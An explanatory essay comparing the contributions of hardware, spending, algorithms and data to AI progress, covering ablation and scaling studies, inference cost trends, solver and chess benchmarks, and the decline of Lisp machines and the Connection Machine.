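Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains came from. They took a modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, tiny by current standards, and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, a procedure called ablation. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. The two largest gains, each 1.87-fold, came from a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during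 training) and from rescaling the numbers inside the network at an earlier point. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and newer schedules for the size of the training steps gave a gain of less than 5 per cent.

Even these figures overstate the combined effect. When the researchers reversed four changes together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.43 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern network than it did alongside the components of its own time, so testing components one at a time exaggerates the value of each new one. Even with further gains from other papers, they could explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold improvement that the 231-model analysis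 implied for 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some gains grow with scale. Before 2017, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can relate all the words in a passage to one another directly. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute.

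The fitted curves explain why the gap widens. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining loss falls as a power of training compute, C:

- transformer: remaining loss ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³
- LSTM: remaining loss ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C⁰·³⁹, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Going from 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP should therefore increase the advantage from the measured 6.3-fold to 24-fold, close to the 26-fold measured in the experiment.

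A second scale-dependent innovation changed how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into model size. With 100 times the compute, a developer would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, which here means roughly tenfold each. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained to test it. The older rule wastes more compute as models grow, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to Chinchilla scaling reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

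They chose that figure as the 2025 frontier because it lies on a long-run trend for notable models, though the largest runs use far more. Extending their curves to it gives a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400-fold:

- 846-fold from the switch to transformers
- nearly 10-fold from Chinchilla scaling
- about 2.5-fold from everything else

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 91 per cent of the gain. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a 6,930-fold gain, or 2.2 times a year. That is close to the rate from the 231-model analysis, even though very few inventions produced the gain.

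### When more compute looks like better algorithms

The measured rate of progress from scale-dependent innovations depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep building the same modern transformer but use more compute every year. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Some of the steady progress in statistical estimates may therefore reflect the growing benefit of developers' switch to transformers in about 2017, rather than a stream of new inventions.

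The size of the estimated gain depends on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the largest transformer run in these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the largest LSTM run less than 10¹⁷, so the curves extend five or six orders of magnitude beyond the data. Small errors in the curves' exponents compound over that distance. In a 2026 revision, the researchers put the gain for 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, about half their first figure. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

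The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and few have tried to do the same with LSTMs. When the researchers turned off dropout, a common setting in LSTMs, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. That is a large change from one setting, and better tuning at each size might narrow the gap further.

Earlier evidence on the exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improved faster with scale in speech models, but Bansal and colleagues found little difference between transformers and designs that mixed them with LSTMs. The transformer's advantage grew about fourfold within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, which is good evidence that it depends on scale, but the evidence for a gain of thousands of times is much weaker.

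If the dependence holds at large scales, algorithmic progress would slow whenever compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (T) times the quality of algorithms (A), but can never exceed T². Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. The paper also mentions that, to get round this limit, researchers who couldn't get more compute might look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

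### Has anything else improved by more than tenfold?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that most talk of exponential algorithmic progress is misleading. Leaving aside the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, he thinks the efficiency of core learning algorithms has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, with a factor of 2 or 3, and five smaller changes with less than 1.5. He adds another factor of 2 for whatever Gundlach and colleagues missed. Much of this tally rests on their experiments, so it is not independent support for their findings.

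Byrnes's first guess was only 3- to 5-fold. He raised it after readers pointed out omissions, including refinements to the mixture-of-experts design in DeepSeek-V3. He counts several kinds of progress separately. One is methods that let models handle long documents, which seem important to him but which he can't quantify. Another is making programs run much faster on the same chips, which has a limit because chips can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time.

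Byrnes's estimate conflicts with that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about 4-fold a year. Over seven years, that would compound to about 16,000-fold. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, if a laboratory buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60 to 40 per cent because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60 per cent, they could call that a 1.5-fold software gain. But multiplying that gain by the growth in chips would overstate the total improvement, because utilisation has only returned to its original level.

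Some readers replied that Amodei may have meant only the current pace, with slower progress in earlier years. He can also see confidential results, whereas Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. Both figures could be roughly right if most of the gains Amodei counts come from things that Byrnes puts in other categories, especially better data.

### The case for better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes that argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He says that Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design and training set-up, and he attributes almost all of the difference to training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic data, such as mathematics, code and test-style questions generated by other models. Laboratories also pay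 experts to write examples. Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each.

He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes settling the matter by training both old and new designs on both old and new data with a fixed amount of compute. Patel and Han ran something close to this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

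The two gains partly overlap. Multiplied together, they come to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions gave only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57 times a year. The measured gain also depends on which tests are used. Models trained on the Pile, a large text collection from 2020, did worse than those trained on its 2019 predecessor, probably because the Pile's patents, legal opinions and scientific papers gave little help with questions about everyday English.

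Patel and Han warn that data quality might matter less for frontier models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may benefit from almost any text. Strict filtering can also leave too little text for a large model, which then has to train on the same text dozens of times. Better recipes may matter more at scale than their 3.7-fold gain suggests, because many of them made large training runs possible by preventing crashes or memory shortages. All of these text collections came largely from the same public web pages, and filtering can't keep improving a fixed stock of text.

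This experiment did not test synthetic data or distillation, which might supply further gains. Ho cites DistilBERT, a distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. But he doubts such methods explain all the progress, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. He also thinks better data explains recent progress more easily than scale-dependence does, because capabilities improved over the year before his survey without much growth in training compute.

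### The missing figures on post-training

At small scale, with public methods and data, pretraining became about 1.6 times as efficient each year. If Ho's guess of 10 times a year is right, the rest must come mainly from the effects of scale, from data that laboratories keep private and from post-training. Of these, researchers know least about post-training, even though it has become central to the best models.

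Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or more than two years of progress at 2.7 times a year. They do not count the extra compute that these models use while answering. Gundlach and colleagues exclude reasoning models because their analysis ends in 2023.

Estimates that include recent models have a different flaw. MIRI compares test scores that reflect post-training with compute figures that mostly exclude it. It believes the omission is harmless for most models in its data, because their post-training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining, but it names Grok 4 as an exception. If laboratories are moving compute from pretraining to post-training, this method would count the shift as algorithmic progress. Correcting the error would require post-training compute figures for leading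 models over time, and developers have published too few to calculate a trend.

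## Which has mattered more, hardware or algorithms?

Rough rates are enough to rank spending, hardware and algorithms. On Epoch AI's figures, frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, with spending contributing a factor of 3.5 and hardware a factor of about 1.43. The table adds algorithmic progress at three possible rates and gives each factor's share of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. The lowest rate, 1.3 times a year, is Byrnes's figure for core learning algorithms since 2018. The middle rate is the standard estimate for language models, rounded, and the highest is Anson Ho's best guess for all training, which includes better data and post-training.

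| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Spending | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 1.3× | 6.5× | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| 3× | 15× | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 32% | 9% | 59% |

Algorithms contribute more than hardware if they improve by a factor of more than about 1.43 a year, or 1.49 on Epoch AI's direct measure of chip price-performance. They contribute more than spending if they improve by a factor of more than 3.5 a year. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress are above the hardware threshold, but only the higher ones are above 3.5.

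At the low end, the ranking depends on whether better data counts as algorithmic progress. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, newer training recipes alone raised efficiency by a factor of 1.24 a year, which is slower than chips improved. Newer data alone raised it by a factor of 1.51 a year, and the two together by a factor of 1.57.

In the longer record, too, spending contributed most and hardware least. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the 231-model analysis in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew by seven orders of magnitude. Algorithms therefore account for 38 per cent of the growth in effective compute. If price-performance rose 40 per cent a year, it improved about 40-fold over the period, so hardware accounts for 14 per cent and spending for 48 per cent. Gundlach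 and colleagues' own estimate of the algorithmic gain is lower, at 3,360-fold, which reduces the share of algorithms to 34 per cent, still more than twice that of hardware.

### The price of running a model

For people who use trained models, the price of completing a task matters more than training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast that price fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest token prices that any provider charged, then fitted a trend to the cost of reaching a given score. Their main analysis included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

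The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The estimate for a software engineering test was a 4.7-fold fall, but it was based on only 13 data points, too few to rule out a rise.

Some of the fall could reflect shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. To reduce this effect, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. The cost for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. The researchers then divided by 1.43 to allow for a 30 per cent yearly fall in hardware prices. That left gains of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better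 data and distillation.

If the difference between the trend for all models and the trend for open models measures competition, algorithms account for 70 per cent of the price fall on the science test, hardware for 21 per cent and competition for 9 per cent. On the mathematics test, algorithms account for 48 per cent, hardware for 15 per cent and competition for 37 per cent. Algorithms have the largest share on both tests, but the margin is uncertain because the low estimates of the algorithmic gain are close to the gain from hardware. The 90 per cent intervals for the algorithmic gain are 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold on science and 1.4-fold to 7.9-fold on mathematics.

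The threefold gain also covers only the models that offered the best value, so it describes what a careful buyer could get rather than how much a typical new model improved. When the researchers included every open model, the hardware-adjusted gain fell to 1.9-fold on the mathematics test and disappeared on the science test. They suggest that many developers were aiming for other qualities, such as speed.

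Byrnes accepts the threefold figure but argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most of it comes from distillation. As the largest models improve, the small ones distilled from them reach higher scores too. If he is right, cheap models depend on continued spending on expensive ones. The cost of running whichever model held the record on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. When the researchers held this cost fixed, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast.

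### Correct answers per watt and per joule

Either hardware or models can appear to have mattered more in measurements of energy use, depending on the unit. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) used about a million chat and reasoning queries to test models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. The share of queries answered successfully rose from 23.2 per cent with their 2023 system (Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000) to 71.3 per cent with their 2025 system (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max). The researchers credit this 3.1-fold gain to models.

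Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold and accuracy per joule rose 18-fold. Better models account for about a threefold gain in each, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for hardware per watt and 5.9 per joule. Hardware's factor is larger per joule because that measure also reflects speed. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that answers in half the time at the same power uses half the energy, but its accuracy per watt doesn't change. On a logarithmic scale, models account for 68 per cent of the gain per watt and 39 per cent of the gain per joule. Power affects whether a laptop overheats, while energy per answer determines the electricity bill.

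The joule figures make hardware progress look faster than it was, because the two chips are more than two years apart. Nvidia was already selling the Quadro in 2019, and Apple introduced the M4 Max in 2024. A 5.9-fold gain over a little more than five years is roughly 40 per cent a year, in line with the usual trend for chips. The 3.1-fold gain from models over about two years is 76 per cent a year, so models improved faster than hardware even in energy terms.

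The gain from models is also a ratio of success rates, not a reduction in the compute needed for a fixed result. A success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so on these queries it could rise only another 1.4-fold, however much algorithms improved. *The Price of Progress* cites the 3.1-fold figure as similar to its own estimate of threefold a year, but the two figures measure different things over different periods.

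### GPT-2 for $73

The falling cost of training a model like GPT-2 is one well-documented example of how the factors combine. In early 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks after three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, halving every nine months on average.

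Byrnes offers a tentative breakdown of the 600-fold gain:

| Source | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimisation for the hardware and set-up | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Hardware contributes slightly more than learning algorithms here, but much less than the three kinds of software improvement together. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat used carefully filtered educational text, which should help particularly on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

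Byrnes did not measure any of these factors separately. His hardware figure assumes that price-performance improved 30 per cent a year. At 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for recent chips, hardware would have improved 16-fold over seven years and would account for 44 per cent of the gain. His figures for learning algorithms and data imply a combined gain of 40-fold, whereas Patel and Han measured a joint gain of about 15-fold from 2019 to 2025. Their experiment covered one year less and used different tests, but it suggests that hardware and optimisation might account for more of the gain than Byrnes estimated.

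### Gains that belong to both sides

Any such breakdown is partly artificial, because some improvements need new hardware and new algorithms at once. Suppose a new chip performs twice as many operations per dollar by using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Models lose accuracy at 4 bits until researchers find a training method that prevents it, and then the cost of training halves. The chip's designers can report a twofold gain in price-performance, and the researchers a twofold gain in efficiency. Multiplying the two would give a fourfold gain, although the cost has only halved.

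Counting the gain from shorter number formats as both hardware and algorithmic progress could distort a large part of the hardware record, since these formats supplied 41 per cent of the gain in Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's price-performance index avoids this by excluding the gain from its measure of hardware progress, so all of it counts as algorithmic progress. A similar problem arises when engineers count restoring lost chip utilisation as algorithmic progress.

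Researchers also disagree about which improvements count as algorithmic. FlashAttention reorganises part of a transformer's calculations and can make some training runs three times as fast on the same chips. Byrnes classes it as an optimisation for particular hardware. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out of their measure of efficiency because it doesn't reduce the number of operations. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) includes it among three algorithmic changes that together made a small version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient.

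Scale-dependent innovations are harder to assign to either hardware or algorithms, because they need more compute to produce their full benefit. Josephson estimates that the transformer and other such innovations can provide gains of 10-fold to 50-fold or more at large scale, and he concludes that hardware and algorithms are complements. One of his examples is multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew.

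Tom Davidson, who researches AI forecasting, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are now fewer frontier training runs. Josephson replies that experiments that leading labs consider small now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most researchers could use a few years ago. This supports his view that compute helps researchers find better algorithms, but it also suggests they don't always need a frontier-sized training run to find them.

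Whether hardware or algorithms contributed more can depend on the scale of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a decade of algorithmic progress may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from five Moore's law doublings in ten years. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their level for the 2023 frontier, they estimate that the algorithmic gain was 3,360-fold.

The difference between 20-fold and 3,360-fold is a factor of 168, which appeared only because developers had both the new algorithms and the compute to exploit them. On a log scale, it makes up about a fifth of the growth in effective compute since 2012. The factor is a rough estimate, but whatever its size, there is no neutral way to divide it among hardware, spending and algorithms.

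### Problems outside AI

Computer scientists have compared hardware and algorithms on older problems, many of which have precise definitions and checkable answers. The broadest comparison is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), which covers 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. Each family contains exact algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson calculated how quickly the number of steps in the worst case had fallen and compared this with how quickly processors had improved on a standard benchmark.

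Whether hardware or algorithms have mattered more depends heavily on the size of the input. A simple sorting method takes a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of items, while a better one takes a number proportional to n log n. The better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Among the algorithm families they could compare, Sherry and Thompson found that 18 per cent improved faster than hardware for inputs of 1,000 items, 30 per cent for a million and 43 per cent for a billion. The median family improved by 6, 15 and 28 per cent a year at those sizes, and would improve faster than hardware only at about a trillion items.

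Progress was also uneven. Nearly half the families improved little or not at all, in some cases because the known algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14 per cent improved more than 10-fold a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose number of steps grew much more slowly as inputs got larger. These comparisons start from the first known algorithm, which was often a crude search that nobody would have run on a large input, so the fastest rates exaggerate the practical benefit. The study also excludes approximate methods, which can be more useful than exact ones.

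Linear programming is one of the best-studied cases. A linear program chooses quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to minimise a cost while satisfying a set of constraints. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best commercial solvers from the beginning and end of that period. They also ran the same old code on an old and a new computer, and the new one was about 20 times as fast.

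Better algorithms made linear programs about 9 times as fast to solve and mixed-integer programs about 50 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, hardware supplied 58 per cent of the total speed-up for linear programs and 43 per cent for mixed-integer programs.

Individual problems varied widely around these averages. One mixed-integer problem took 32 hours with the old software and computer and less than 3 seconds with the new ones, a 44,000-fold gain, because the new software no longer had to search 28,000 branches of possible solutions. The speedup on another problem was only 33-fold. The averages also leave out 149 problems that none of the old programs could solve within 24 hours. Koch and colleagues explain that when a previously unsolvable problem is first solved, it is almost always because of better algorithms. Hardware and algorithms then both reduce the solving time until the problem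 becomes easy, after which most further gains come from hardware.

The answer also depends on the period. Koch and colleagues cite earlier work by Robert Bixby, a pioneer of commercial solvers, which credited hardware and algorithms with a thousandfold gain each in linear programming up to 2001. The solver company Gurobi (2017) reported that one production-planning problem took 1.5 hours with a 1997 solver and 59 seconds with a 2003 version. But it also reported little progress in linear programming algorithms since 2004.

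Mixed-integer algorithms kept improving for longer. Hernandez and Brown found that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a 780,000-fold gain from software between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold gain from hardware between 1993 and 2015. The hardware figure probably describes whole supercomputers, which also grew because their owners bought more processors. A doubling every two years would have improved hardware only about 2,000-fold over those 22 years, and by that measure algorithms would be far ahead.

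New hardware has since changed which algorithms work best. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs in 2020, because GPUs are best at dense grids of numbers and these problems consist mostly of zeros. Researchers have since developed methods that suit GPUs better. In *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026), one such solver was 2.6 times as fast as Gurobi's interior-point method, an established approach, across 992 linear programs, and 2.1 times as fast under a much stricter accuracy requirement. Both the GPU and the new method contributed to that gain.

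Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested hardware and algorithms separately and together. SAT solvers are programs that determine whether some combination of inputs makes a logical formula true. The researchers ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas the best solver in each group completed.

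| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 73 | 93 |
| New solvers | 106 | 195 |

New software on the old computer solved slightly more formulas than old software on the new one. Compared with the old solvers on the old computer, new hardware alone added 20 solved formulas and new software alone added 33, but together they added 122. Faster hardware also helped some solvers more than others. The oldest completed only three more formulas on the 2019 computer, while one from 2003 went from 37 to 93.

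Algorithms have a clearer lead in chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one, while the speed of a good desktop processor rose 8-fold over the same period. Algorithms therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, so algorithms supplied 63 per cent of the logarithmic gain. The test used games of 30 seconds or less, and the ratio might differ in longer ones.

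An earlier experiment by the same author, *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimates that a 2016 version of Stockfish could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. The newer algorithms reduced the computation needed by at most two to three orders of magnitude compared with the programs of the time. Their advantage was smaller on even older computers, which were too slow to play well with any program.

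## Why did the specialised computers of the 1980s and 1990s lose to ordinary microprocessors?

With the right program, a desktop computer from 1994 could have played world-class chess. It was cheap because its processor sold in huge numbers. Over the previous decade, several companies had tried to beat such processors with other kinds of machine. Lisp machines ran one programming language efficiently, the Connection Machine divided work among thousands of tiny processors, and other designs replaced silicon with faster materials. Some of these machines were well ahead of ordinary computers at first, but by the mid-1990s their makers had gone bankrupt or left the market.

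### Hardware built for one language

In the 1970s many American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed for working with symbols and lists. A Lisp variable can hold a number, a piece of text or a list, and can change from one to another while the program runs, so the computer has to check that two values are numbers before adding them. Lists also grow and shrink, so the system must keep finding memory for new items and reclaiming memory the program no longer needs (garbage collection). Ordinary computers needed extra instructions for both the checks and the memory management.

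Lisp programs were also running out of memory. The PDP-10, a computer that many AI laboratories used, could address only about one megabyte, which Gabriel and Steele's *Evolution of Lisp* describes as a severe constraint by the mid-1970s. Researchers usually had to share the machine as well. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), fifteen members of the AI laboratory used one computer.

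Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt, who worked at the laboratory, responded by building a personal computer for Lisp. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain in *Symbolics, Inc* that each 32-bit word in the early design held 28 bits of data and a 4-bit tag for the data's type. The processor read the tags itself and blocked illegal operations, so programs needed fewer checking instructions. According to a technical summary by Symbolics, which became the leading maker of these machines, the tags also meant that programmers had to declare data types less often. Later models had instructions that only the garbage collector used. Programs were also more compact. A short factorial function took 160 bits on Knight's machine and 576 on the PDP-10.

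Greenblatt and Knight disagreed about how to sell the design, and in 1980 their colleagues split between two companies, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. Xerox and Texas Instruments later entered the market with their own models.

The size of the initial advantage depended on the task. On a set of small Lisp tests from the first half of the 1980s, the Symbolics 3600 was about two to four times as fast as the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer. Its lead was far larger on some operations. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics, said that passing a message between two objects in a program took 3.5 microseconds on a 3600 and about 1,000 on a conventional computer. He also claimed that Lisp programmers were ten times as productive on his machines, which had unusually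 good debugging tools. That was a seller's estimate, but many users admired the tools. As late as January 1987, Moon (1987), a Symbolics founder who helped design the machines, wrote that for the demanding programs they were meant to run, "just another PC or Unix clone won't do".

### The crossover

By the following year, an ordinary workstation was often faster. Stanford University's Knowledge Systems Laboratory (KSL) ran two of its own Lisp programs on 22 systems between October 1987 and January 1989. One program, a general problem solver called SOAR, solved a sliding-tile puzzle. The other, BB1, repeatedly added, looked up and deleted items in a shared data store. KSL set up each computer as a researcher would normally use it, without expert tuning. The table gives times in seconds for some of the systems.

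| System | Type | Running SOAR | Running BB1 | Compiling SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun 4/260 | Workstation | 58 | 56 | 307 |
| Texas Instruments Explorer II Plus | Lisp machine | 62 | 17 | 78 |
| Compaq 386 | Personal computer | 126 | 47 | 386 |
| Symbolics 3645 | Lisp machine | 193 | 111 | 252 |
| Xerox 1186 | Lisp machine | 1,519 | 559 | 1,800 |

The Sun workstation ran SOAR 3.3 times as fast as the Symbolics 3645, and BB1 twice as fast. Even the Compaq, a personal computer with an Intel processor, beat the Symbolics machine on both. These were only two programs, and neither made much use of virtual memory, which large Lisp programs often needed. KSL also warned that a good programming environment could matter more than running speed. The Symbolics machine compiled programs faster than the Sun or the Compaq, which mattered to developers who changed their code often.

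In 1988, a specialised design for Lisp could still keep up if its maker had the resources to update it. Texas Instruments' Explorer II Plus nearly matched the Sun on SOAR, ran BB1 more than three times as fast and compiled SOAR in a quarter of the time. Texas Instruments was a large chip maker, whereas small firms such as Symbolics usually had to use manufacturing technology a few generations old.

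Symbolics was losing on price as well. The price of its machines had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, but Graylin and colleagues put the 1988 range for the 3600 series at $36,000 to $125,000, compared with $14,000 for the cheapest Sun that could run Lisp well enough for development. The Sun could also run a wide range of other programs. Xerox had tried to compete on price with the 1186, a machine it sold for $15,865 in 1985, but the 1186 was very slow in KSL's tests.

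Better software helped ordinary computers catch up. Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, recalls in *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* that new techniques produced versions of Lisp for conventional hardware that were "good enough for most purposes". The compiler made a large difference. On the Sun 3/75, an older Sun model, the program SOAR took 278 seconds with Lucid's Lisp system and 697 seconds with Kyoto Common Lisp, so a buyer could run it 2.5 times as fast on the same computer by choosing different software.

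### A small market against a mass market

Weinreb explains that workstation makers could use the ever faster and cheaper processors from Intel, Motorola and IBM, while Symbolics had to pay for its own. Suppose a new processor costs $20 million to design. A company that sells 2,000 machines has to recover $10,000 from each buyer, while one that sells two million chips has to recover only $10 per chip. The larger seller can therefore charge less and still pay for the next design. Symbolics built only about 1,000 to 2,000 machines of the 3600 type, by Phillips's account, and the worldwide total for all Lisp machines was around 7,000 in 1988.

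A specialised design's performance advantage also shrinks while engineers are still working on it. Ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year at their peak, a rate that erases a threefold lead in less than three years. Graylin and colleagues report that the 3600 series was about a year late and its successor about two years late. At that peak rate, ordinary processors would improve by a factor of 2.2 during a two-year delay, cutting a threefold lead to about 1.4. Thompson and Spanuth later built a break-even model of this kind of competition between a specialised chip and an improving ordinary processor.

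Software also favoured ordinary workstations. KSL could run the same programs on 22 systems because the programs were written in Common Lisp, a standard version of the language. Customers could move such programs from a Lisp machine to a Sun fairly easily. They had less reason to move the other way, because a growing body of software for Unix, the operating system most workstations used, did not run on Lisp machines. Symbolics hoped other companies would write applications for its hardware, but Weinreb says only one, the design-software company ICAD, ever sold a product that ran exclusively on it.

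Another explanation for the failure, poor management, also has some support. Graylin and colleagues make this case with many examples. Symbolics designed its own monitors, leased offices it didn't need, and for years refused to sell its much-admired software without the hardware. Its investors cut a project to put Lisp on Intel processors. In early 1988 the board removed Noftsker and the company's president, who disagreed about whether to sell current products more widely or keep developing new hardware. Weinreb accepts much of this account.

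But bad management at Symbolics can't explain why all the other Lisp machine makers failed too. LMI went bankrupt in April 1987, Xerox closed its Lisp spin-off in 1989, and Texas Instruments ended the Explorer line in early 1991 even though it had fast hardware and other sources of income. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Knight thought the company would probably have struggled even with better managers.

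Cuts in military spending also hurt sales. Graylin and colleagues emphasise the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, which funded many AI projects. Weinreb disputes that detail but agrees that many customers depended on grants from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which cut its funding in the late 1980s. A backlash against expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, further reduced demand. These cuts explain why laboratories bought fewer machines, but not why those that still had money preferred Suns. Symbolics' product revenue also fell from $101.6 million to $82.1 million in fiscal 1987, before the backlash, which Weinreb dates to around 1988.

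The small number of buyers made competition from workstations harder to survive. Phillips writes that by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Symbolics needed new customers to pay for new designs, but those customers could buy cheaper workstations instead. The accounts of Symbolics therefore best support the view that it failed because of cheap general-purpose processors, portable software and a small market, and that funding cuts and mismanagement hastened the end. By 1999, an ordinary DEC Alpha processor could emulate Symbolics' hardware and run its software about as fast as Symbolics' fastest chips had.

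### The Connection Machine

Thinking Machines, founded in 1983, took a different approach. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, wanted to build a computer that worked more like a brain, with many simple parts operating at once. His Connection Machine had 64,000 tiny processors, each handling one bit at a time. They all carried out the same instruction together, each on its own piece of data. To brighten an image, for example, the machine could give each processor one pixel and change all the pixels at once. But when different pieces of data needed different instructions, some processors had to wait while others worked.

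One-bit processors were also poorly suited to scientific arithmetic. Adding two 32-bit numbers one bit at a time takes about 32 steps, so 64,000 processors can complete an average of 2,000 additions per step. Multiplying two such numbers by the simplest method takes about 1,000 steps, so the rate falls to 64 multiplications per step. Numbers with fractions need further steps to line up their digits. The first model, the CM-1, had no facility for floating-point arithmetic and could not run Fortran, the standard language of scientific computing.

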